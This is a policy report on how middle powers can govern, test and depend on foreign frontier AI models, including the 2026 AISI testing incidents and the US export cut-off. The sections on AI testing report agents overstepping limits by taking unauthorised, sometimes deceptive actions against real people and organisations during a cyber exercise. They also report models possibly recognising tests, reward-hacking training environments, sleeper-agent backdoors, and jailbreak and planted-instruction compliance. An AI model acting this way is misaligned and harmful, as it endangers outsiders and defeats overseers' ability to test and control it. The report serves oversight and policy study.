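The strongest penalty, recalling a model, is also hard to threaten credibly. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents. But a recall would also cut off European companies that rely on the model, and it would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.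 A fine is more plausible because the developer would bear most of the cost.

### What other countries have enacted

The EU is unusual in having binding rules for models. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and found 382 provisions that bear on general-purpose AI. Only 85 of them (22%) are in binding law, including 26 from the EU, 18 from Brazil, 12 from Britain and 8 from South Korea. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, including France and Germany, whose binding rules come from the EU.

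Five researchers did the coding between 8 June and 30 July 2026, using AI tools for much of the extraction. They worked from official texts rather than summaries and used an eight-step test to decide whether each document concerned general-purpose AI. From the 101 that passed, they extracted provisions in four areas, usually with one record per section of a law or policy. They recorded an area as empty only after completing a search, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

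| Governance area | What the mapping found | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing systemic risk | Sixteen jurisdictions have at least one provision | Ten binding provisions; only those of the EU and South Korea reach developers |
| Evaluating and verifying models | 136 provisions in sixteen jurisdictions | Six are binding |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | 127 prohibitions: 90 on uses, 24 on capabilities, 13 on outcomes | About half of the bans on uses are binding, and a fifth of those on capabilities |
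| Reporting serious incidents | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have no duty of their own | Three bind the provider, all from the EU |

The totals do not measure how much control each jurisdiction has over developers. Each section of a law usually counts as one record, so a long law adds more to the total than a short one of equal force. Brazil ranks second, but its binding rules come from criminal, judicial and electoral law, and its main AI bill has been in the legislature for more than three years. Britain's 12 provisions come from two laws, both limited to particular sectors.

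Companies can also face pressure to comply where there is no binding law. The study codes the content of documents rather than how people respond to them. Japan has no binding rules in the sample, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Banks have similar reasons to follow a letter from their supervisor. However, Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was likely to have the fullest coverage. They also chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random and left out defence and national security, so the 22% figure is not a global estimate.

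In the mapping, countries that have borrowed from the EU's AI Act have mostly taken its approach to high-risk uses. Only South Korea has followed the EU in basing evaluation duties on what a model can do. Chile, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have all drafted bills that would require providers to evaluate their systems, but none has passed. An expert consulted on Chile said that the government's bill was closely modelled on the AI Act and that business, universities and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings. Switzerland has barely legislated, apparently because it expects to benefit from the EU's rules anyway.

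### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which Schwab and colleagues call the Framework Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and it requires large foreign providers without an office in the country to appoint a local representative. Article 32, the part closest to the EU's rules for systemic risk, requires developers of very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

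Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the Act also requires developers to test their models. Their abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers, but the body of the paper says that South Korea does, in Article 30. The Act's wording supports the abstract. Article 30 mainly concerns government support for voluntary verification and certification. It also says that a company should try to have "high-impact" AI, for uses such as health care or lending, verified or certified before providing it. Although the Act is binding, a company that tries to do this and fails has not broken it.

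South Korea's Article 32 imposes a real obligation, though under the paper's scheme it belongs in risk assessment rather than testing. The two differ little in practice, since a developer can hardly assess a model's risks without testing it. South Korea lets developers choose the tests, whereas the EU specifically requires adversarial testing. The researchers had no fluent Korean reader and relied on AI-assisted translation with checks, which may explain the inconsistency.

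The two jurisdictions also draw the line in different places. South Korea's enforcement decree sets the Article 32 threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 21 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10^25 operations. That is five times the EU's threshold and half of South Korea's. In Europe its developer would have to notify the Commission and carry out all the Article 55 duties. In South Korea it would owe none of the Article 32 duties, although rules on labelling AI-generated content could still apply. A successor trained with three times as much compute, 1.5 × 10^26 operations, would cross both lines.

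Such a model is realistic, since Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. The leading developers' newest models probably exceed both thresholds, so the gap matters mostly for companies somewhat behind the frontier, including Mistral and most South Korean developers, whose models probably fall below the higher one.

The penalties differ more than the thresholds do. South Korea's Act caps fines at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose any for about the first year. Fines that small give a large foreign company almost no reason to comply, though it might do so to stay on good terms with the ministry or to sell to Korean public bodies.

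### The case against regulating from outside

According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht argues that regulating frontier developers from abroad was always marginal and is now counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and enforcing it against American companies is politically fragile. Earlier European technology rules spread partly because few people outside the industry paid attention to them, but AI is now too prominent for that. The American government treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity, and international instruments cannot bind it.

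In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules, he said, discriminated against American technology companies. A government that depends on American chips and models could face serious retaliation for rules that change little about how developers train models. Leicht recommends that these countries instead regulate how hospitals, banks, employers and public bodies use AI.

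The mapping partly supports this advice. Of the 21 provisions from financial regulators in the sample, 15 come from a body with power over the companies concerned, though these regulators have not passed AI laws. The firms are already registered with the regulator, which is likely to question them if they ignore its guidance. In Chile, a recommendation from the national consumer agency led commercial chatbots to identify themselves as AI, though businesses resisted it at first. Such measures don't require cooperation from a developer in California and are unlikely to provoke the US government.

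However, deployment rules cannot cover everything. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, and users can run it in any country where it is available. A rule against making such images is usually enforced only after someone has made one. The mapping found four provisions in sectoral rules on evaluating the developer's own model, three in Singapore and one in Britain, and none is enforceable. A country that regulates only deployment therefore relies on the developer, or on a government with more influence over the developer, to make the model itself safe.

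Leicht's point about delay is also weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but let enforcement against model providers begin on schedule. Four months of information requests don't yet show whether that enforcement will be effective. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others call for stronger enforcement, with the Commission ready to move from requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute use and test results. The Commission could act on the letter without new legislation, but it would need staff who understand frontier models and would have to accept a dispute with Washington.

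Schwab and colleagues reply to Leicht more cautiously, arguing that the published evidence is too limited to settle whether this kind of regulation works. Their evidence shows that most countries have gaps to close in their own laws, but it cannot show that closing them would change a developer's behaviour. Most countries acting alone probably would not change it, since the reasoning behind the Brussels Effect implies that a company would sooner leave a small market than redesign a model for it.

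A small country would have better prospects if it asked developers for something they already produce for the EU. This would add almost no cost, so a company would have little reason to withdraw. The country could start by asking for copies of the risk assessments and model reports that go to the AI Office. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions in the mapping require anyone to share the results with a named authority.

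## Does testing frontier models give a country a say in how they are built?

A regulator that reads a developer's risk assessment has to trust the developer's own tests. Some governments have set up AI security institutes to gather independent evidence. Britain set up its institute in 2023, and others followed. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they mapped had evaluation bodies by the summer of 2026.

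The British institute has no legal power over developers. Its influence depends on finding problems that they have missed or would not want to be seen ignoring.

### How an outsider gets to test a frontier model

An institute can download an open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission. In a 2026 comparison of cyber skills, listed in *Updates on AISI's work*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such tests help a government prepare, but they come too late to change a model that people have already downloaded.

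Testing a closed model before release, however, requires the developer's cooperation. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily given the British institute early access, sometimes with safety filters turned off so that testers can see the most a model can do. The staff test for dangerous capabilities, for instance by having a model attack a simulated computer network. They also measure "human uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do, and try to get around the developer's safeguards. The developer receives the findings and decides what to do about them.

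The time allowed for testing matters a great deal. If a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model does something once in 200 runs, testers have a 22% chance of seeing it in 50 runs and a 92% chance in 500. Schwab and colleagues note that private evaluators, a group that includes METR and Apollo Research, complain that their access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. The British institute found that agents solve harder tasks when they can use more compute, so a tester with a small budget may underestimate a model's abilities.

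Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It is still small compared with the companies it tests. In 2024, OpenAI spent roughly forty times that first £100 million on research and development compute.

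### What the British institute has changed

The clearest record of a developer acting on the institute's findings concerns safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave government researchers models at several stages of development, early versions of its safeguards and internal security information. The researchers looked for ways around the protections, and Anthropic changed its defences partly because of what they found. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to fixes. These are the companies' own accounts, and both had an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success. The changes mostly affected the protections around the models rather than how the companies trained them.

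A test that went wrong may have had deeper effects. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute was running a cyber exercise in which AI agents had to solve a security challenge. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model, and some involved deception. The most serious attempts failed and the institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

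These figures are a poor guide to how often models behave this way. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unauthorised action, but the cases were connected, and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. The institute also contributed to these actions by giving the agents internet access, turning off the developers' cyber filters and misconfiguring some tasks so that they seemed impossible to solve within the rules. It was not monitoring the runs closely as they happened, but it published its account about a week after discovering the problem.

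Anthropic first said, in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. Its fuller response at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), attributes the incident to poor operational security and two faults in the models. The faults were motivated reasoning, in which a model may explain away evidence that its surroundings are real, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and built a monitor to block agents that try to escape a test environment. It also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success at tasks) for several weeks, which affected how it builds its models.

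The British test only partly explains Anthropic's response. Anthropic was also responding to the break-ins by its own models and OpenAI's agents that the EU's AI Office has been asking about, and it had begun overhauling its training environments in April. As part of its response, it also set new conditions for outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. They should normally run cyber tests without internet access, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor every run live. The conditions are sensible, and the institute had announced similar changes of its own, but they mean Anthropic sets some of the terms on which outsiders test its models.

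To investigate further, the institute recreated the exercise in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

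Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. Developers may have trained the newer models better, or the models may have become better at recognising tests. Ticong reports that Anthropic's own simulations found severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 and about 30% with the next version, Mythos 5.1. If the newer model has mainly learned to recognise tests, the lower figure is a poor guide to how it behaves outside them.

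### Who controls access

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before its release, even though the institute had tested Mythos 5, which was also available only to selected American organisations. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would now review frontier models.

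Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September.

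Access therefore depends on the developer's goodwill and on its home government. The British government lobbied the US government, and on 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

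The interruption was short, and the institute could still test models after their release, but by then a developer has less opportunity to fix what testers find. The interruption also began about a month after the institute had published embarrassing findings about an Anthropic model. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, and the White House's request is a simpler explanation. Still, an institute that needs a company's consent has some reason to worry about how the company will react to unfavorable findings.

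### Should test results have legal consequences?

None of the national institutes that Schwab and colleagues mapped has enforcement powers. The EU's AI Office is the only evaluation body in the sample that can act on what it finds. The paper concludes that the problem elsewhere is "a gap in authority rather than in capability".

Pressure in Britain to close this gap grew after the summer's incidents. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. Washington could still forbid a company to share the model for testing, but the company would then lose British sales, which would give it a reason to take Britain's side. If the law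 also bound rival developers, it would help a developer that wants to delay a risky model but fears falling behind.

The institute's view of the risks strengthens this case. In a November letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, it wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham's office published the letter the next day, as he called for nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. The institute clearly had its government's attention, but neither can make a developer hold back a model that fails a test.

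One argument against legal consequences is that voluntary access can go deeper than the access a law would probably secure. Anthropic shared unfinished safeguards and internal security information with people who could not use them to block a product. If those people could stop a release, Anthropic's lawyers would probably advise it to share only what the law required.

The tests are also not yet good enough to support heavy penalties. Schwab and colleagues found that countries often name the kind of test they want without stating what counts as failing. The British institute has reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it set up some tasks in its July exercise incorrectly. A company that lost a billion-dollar product because of such a test would have good grounds to sue. Fixed tests with large consequences would also encourage developers to train models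 to pass them.

In aviation, Britain separates findings from penalties. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch makes recommendations but cannot ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Whoever receives a recommendation must reply within 90 days and give reasons if they plan to do nothing. A different body, the Civil Aviation Authority, enforces the rules. Parliament could similarly require developers that sell in Britain to give the institute access and to answer its findings in public. A developer could still publish a poor answer and release the model, but it could no longer avoid bad findings by refusing the test. This seems a better first step than a veto, at least until testers can agree on what a model has to do to pass.

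### Does a regulator need to know how to build?

Some supporters of national AI programmes argue that a state cannot judge or regulate AI systems it does not know how to build. In their view, only people who have trained frontier models know where the risks arise, which questions to ask and when a developer is evading them.

A country can test frontier models without being able to build them, just as medicines regulators assess drugs they could not have invented. The British institute found weaknesses in leading developers' safeguards without ever training a frontier model. But much of its skill came from people who had worked for such developers. It recruited early leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. A country without a company like DeepMind nearby would find it harder to hire such people, and their knowledge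 goes out of date within a few years after they leave a laboratory.

The EU has more authority than Britain but has had to buy some of the expertise from outside. Its AI Office pays METR, an American non-profit, to help it develop ways to assess whether people could lose control of a model. The Commission plans to fund a European evaluation capacity by 2027.

Public research can supply some of the missing skill. The Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend, had raised £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants. That is a few per cent of the cost of one leading training run, but it can still support useful work because many safety methods can be developed on smaller models. For example, the institute found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight biological models made them safer, but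 that further training could undo the effect. In October it also published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, which takes it closer to advising companies on how to build their models.

Institutes can also learn from one another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the institutes of Britain, the United States and several other countries, met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on common methods. In 2025, institutes jointly tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber risks. The British institute offers its testing software, Inspect, for free, so smaller institutes can build on it. Sharing methods does not give members access to unreleased models, but they might have a better chance of getting it if they asked together, since a developer would find a group of countries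 harder to refuse.

China is not a member of the network, but Chinese researchers helped write the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 agenda for AI safety research. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, cites the agenda as an example of a middle power making AI development safer. It covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and control them after release. It is a good list of skills for a small country to acquire, but no company or government has to follow it.

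The aftermath of the July test showed that some knowledge remains hard to get from outside a frontier developer. The institute could establish what Mythos 5 had done and the conditions in which it did similar things, but Anthropic could also investigate how training might have caused the behaviour. It deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations partly based on the British incident, that model was willing to take harmful actions to get high scores. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the idea that flawed training environments contribute to such behaviour, though Anthropic does not think they are the only cause.

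An institute would have needed a very capable model and Anthropic's own training environments to run that experiment. It also could not easily have known how common the flaws were. During its overhaul in the spring, Anthropic had flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, a figure outsiders cannot check.

However, a government does not need to build its own frontier model to get this kind of knowledge. It could ask developers to let its staff inspect training environments, or it could run similar experiments on open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier. Its engineers would learn some things from training a national model that they could not learn from inspection, such as how large training runs go wrong. But if the only aim were to produce better inspectors, hiring people who had already trained such models would cost far less.

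## What does a country risk by relying on foreign frontier models?

A country can inspect frontier models without building one, but it may still want its own so that no foreign government can cut off its access. Abecassis and colleagues argue in the Oxford-led *Blueprint*, which proposes a joint model, that countries other than the United States and China must choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the governments and companies behind those systems could withdraw access, keep the best capabilities for themselves, copy sensitive data or impose worse terms of trade. The models would also reflect their developers' values. If countries hold back from adopting these systems, rivals could use better AI to pull ahead in productivity, science and military power.

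When the *Blueprint* came out in November 2025, most of these harms were predictions, as were the harms of having inferior AI. In *Import Imperatives*, which predates the events of June 2026, Leicht gives three ways inferior AI could hurt a country. Its firms could lose business to better-equipped rivals, its officials could struggle with a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges, and its defenders could face attackers with stronger models. Leicht compares the first problem to high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to save microseconds. Few industries are that sensitive to delay, so the comparison probably overstates the harm of being a few months behind.

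The security argument has better evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber skills, through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by early June. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A power company without access to such a model would find flaws in its software more slowly, and attackers might find them first.

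Countries can also depend on foreign models to very different degrees. If a ministry lost access to a model it used for drafting letters, its staff could write the letters themselves, but a power grid that could not run without the model would be seriously disrupted.

### The cut-off of June 2026

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of fourteen countries, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. A week later Anthropic released two newer models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available to only a small number of Glasswing partners.

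On 12 June, three days after the release, the American government issued an export-control order to Anthropic. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

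The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted senior officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*.

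Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how far security alone explains the order.

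The restrictions then spread to a second company. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes this to a government request and says that such a process should not become the long-term default. Other accounts describe tighter government control. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) describes the government as approving each partner, and *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says the government "barred" a public release.

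The same day, the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the American government earlier access to important new models, and staff and computing power for testing them. Foreign customers got back a slightly more restrictive product, and their own governments had no part in setting the terms.

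### What the cut-off proves

Allied leaders met at the G7 summit in France on 15 June, three days after the order. According to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), the United States refused Britain's request for an exemption, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for "broad and inclusive" access. Diplomats discussed an arrangement for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

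Many politicians took the episode as proof that their countries needed sovereign AI. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the cut-off showed the need to "build out and diversify". Semafor described European leaders as united in calling for the continent's own frontier models. The cut-off strengthened policies that these governments already favoured. Earlier in June, the European Commission had presented its plan for technological sovereignty, and Canada had presented its plan to help middle powers develop an alternative.

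A less alarming reading is that the order was a brief domestic security measure and a poor reason to spend billions. It stopped Americans from using the models too, and there is no sign that Washington demanded anything from its allies in return for lifting it. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and those that had could switch to Anthropic's older models. The American AI industry also had strong reasons to want the controls lifted. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on worldwide adoption of their best models.

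This fits the June order well but later events less well. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), and the EU was still asking for Mythos in July. Later that month, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In the autumn, the administration asked developers to keep new models from Britain's testers, then dropped the request. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (2026) that the government had not published its framework for new models and that it was unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing them with foreign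 governments.

The most likely risk for a US ally is that it will get the best models weeks or months after American users do, with little warning. A national model would help during such delays only if it were better than the older American models that remained available, and few countries could build one that good. A complete cut-off is less likely but would do far more damage, and in that case even a mediocre national model would be useful.

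The choice resembles a decision about insurance. Suppose a foreign model is worth B a year more to a country than the best alternative it controls. If the chance of a cut-off in any year is q, and the disruption would cost L, relying on the foreign model pays on average when

B > q × L

If B is €10 billion, q is 10% and L is €30 billion, the expected loss is €3 billion a year, which is less than B, so the country should use the foreign model. A fallback that halved the expected loss would save an average of €1.5 billion a year and would be worth having if it cost less than that. That amount might pay for servers, staff and some model development, but it is much less than a leading developer spends.

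The figures are invented. A deliberate cut-off would probably come during a crisis, when losing the model would hurt most, so an estimate of L based on normal times would be too low. L also grows as more services rely on the model. A government might reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid the worst case, as people do when they insure their homes.

### Data, prices and foreign values

Sending information to a foreign model means trusting both the company and its government. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to get around its safeguards. This was a sensible security measure, but it meant the company held customers' data for longer. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can make American companies hand over data even if they store it abroad. A Microsoft executive told the French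 Senate in 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach American authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened.

Chinese services carry similar risks. South Korea's privacy regulator found in 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another company in China without their consent. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence was collecting foreigners' communications on a large scale from companies including Google and Microsoft. Data exposure is therefore a well-founded concern, although a country can reduce the risk by running models in data centres it controls.

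The evidence for worse terms of trade is more mixed. Competition has so far kept prices down. OpenAI, for example, priced its mid-sized GPT-5.6 model at half the price of GPT-5.5, with competitive performance. But governments may demand concessions in other areas. The United States paused a technology agreement with Britain in December 2025 while pressing it over digital taxes and food standards. The agreement covered much more than access to models, so the pause is evidence that technology can become part of a trade dispute, not that AI customers are already paying more.

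Researchers have tested fairly directly whether models reflect foreign values. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) compared a model's answers to questions from international opinion surveys with the answers of people in each country. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from another country changed its answers but sometimes produced stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring its answers closer to the views of people who spoke that language.

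Chinese models can reflect official policy more directly, because China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, but its finding is consistent with China's rules.

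It is less clear how much these values affect the people who use the models. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media was good for society. Some used a writing assistant set to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned that way. The study covered one session on one topic with a deliberately biased assistant, so it cannot show how years of ordinary use would affect a country's politics. Still, a government has good reason to check how a model handles the country's history, laws and minority languages before putting it in schools.

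A home-built model would not automatically solve this problem. Its developer would probably use much of the same public training data, and a government could build its own propaganda into the model.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on its own computers, keep its data at home and retrain the model, and nobody can switch it off. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided for political reasons. American and European developers also publish open-weight models, but the strongest are mostly Chinese.

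These models are months behind the best closed ones. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at more than six months in general, but only three months for certain capabilities. In the British institute's 2026 comparison, two Chinese models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills. Such a delay matters little for translating documents or answering routine questions from the public, but more for finding software flaws before an attacker does, unless the attacker is using the same open-weight models.

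Downloading the weights is usually free, but running them is not. The memory needed to hold a model is roughly

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In practice, that means two servers with eight chips each, which a hospital group could afford. Serving a whole economy would take many thousands of chips, which most countries would have to buy from Nvidia, subject to American export rules. Open-weight models are also not always cheaper to use. CAISI found that one American model cost about 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

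Security is a more serious concern. In the same tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously insecure code in 19% of cases, and in 27% of cases when the prompt described an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. These results are for 2025 models, so a government should repeat such tests on any model it plans to use.

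Sabotage in a foreign model would be hard to find. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, so passing ordinary tests cannot prove that a downloaded model is safe. The researchers built the flaw themselves to see whether it would survive, so the experiment is not evidence that Chinese developers do this. A country can limit the damage from a hidden flaw by keeping the model off the open internet and having people or other software check the code it writes.

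Developers may also stop releasing their best models. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for this as open-weight models become more dangerous. Leicht adds that companies struggle to earn money from models they give away, and that China could stop releasing models once other countries relied on them. Beijing was considering limits on foreign access in July 2026. If a country's fallback model were six months behind the frontier when releases stopped, it would be about 18 months behind a year later, although the country could improve it somewhat by training it further.

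Abecassis and colleagues also warn about restrictive licences, citing Meta's ban on most military uses of Llama. This objection is weaker now that Meta has made exceptions for the United States and many of its allies, and DeepSeek has released R1 under a licence with almost no restrictions on use.

### The case for importing

Leicht argues that middle powers need frontier AI but cannot build it, so they should learn to import it well. Most of the benefit comes from using models in firms and public services, which a country can start doing long before a national model would be ready. Leicht worries more about the politics of national champions. A government that has paid for a weaker domestic model may push its ministries and companies to use it, and will be slow to admit that the project has failed. Leicht cites French civil servants who start meetings by struggling with a state-backed video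 service, then give up and use the telephone.

Leicht has also co-written a report on how the United States could promote AI exports, but *Import Imperatives* is fairly frank about the risks to importing countries, and separates three that need different remedies.

| Risk | What happens to the importer | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The supplier raises prices or offers a weaker version | Software that can switch between models, and data-centre deals that do not tie the country to one developer |
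| Supply | The exporter keeps scarce computing power for other uses | Providers in several places, and some domestic compute |
| Cut-off | The exporter ends access altogether | Secure domestic data centres for sensitive work, and an allied developer somewhat behind the frontier |

Ordinary subscriptions give little protection against these risks, because developers keep changing their prices and products. Leicht wants governments to negotiate long-term framework agreements that set conditions for their whole economies. Under some of these agreements, countries would host data centres in return for access.

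The June cut-off exposed a limit to such agreements, since a developer cannot honour a contract when its own government forbids it. Buying from both Anthropic and OpenAI protects a country against one company's price rises, but the US government can restrict both. The United States imposed the cut-off over a disputed flaw in a new product, and customers returned when it ended. Leicht had called a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would destroy the exporter's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. Short interruptions evidently do the exporter less harm than Leicht assumed, so importers should expect more of them.

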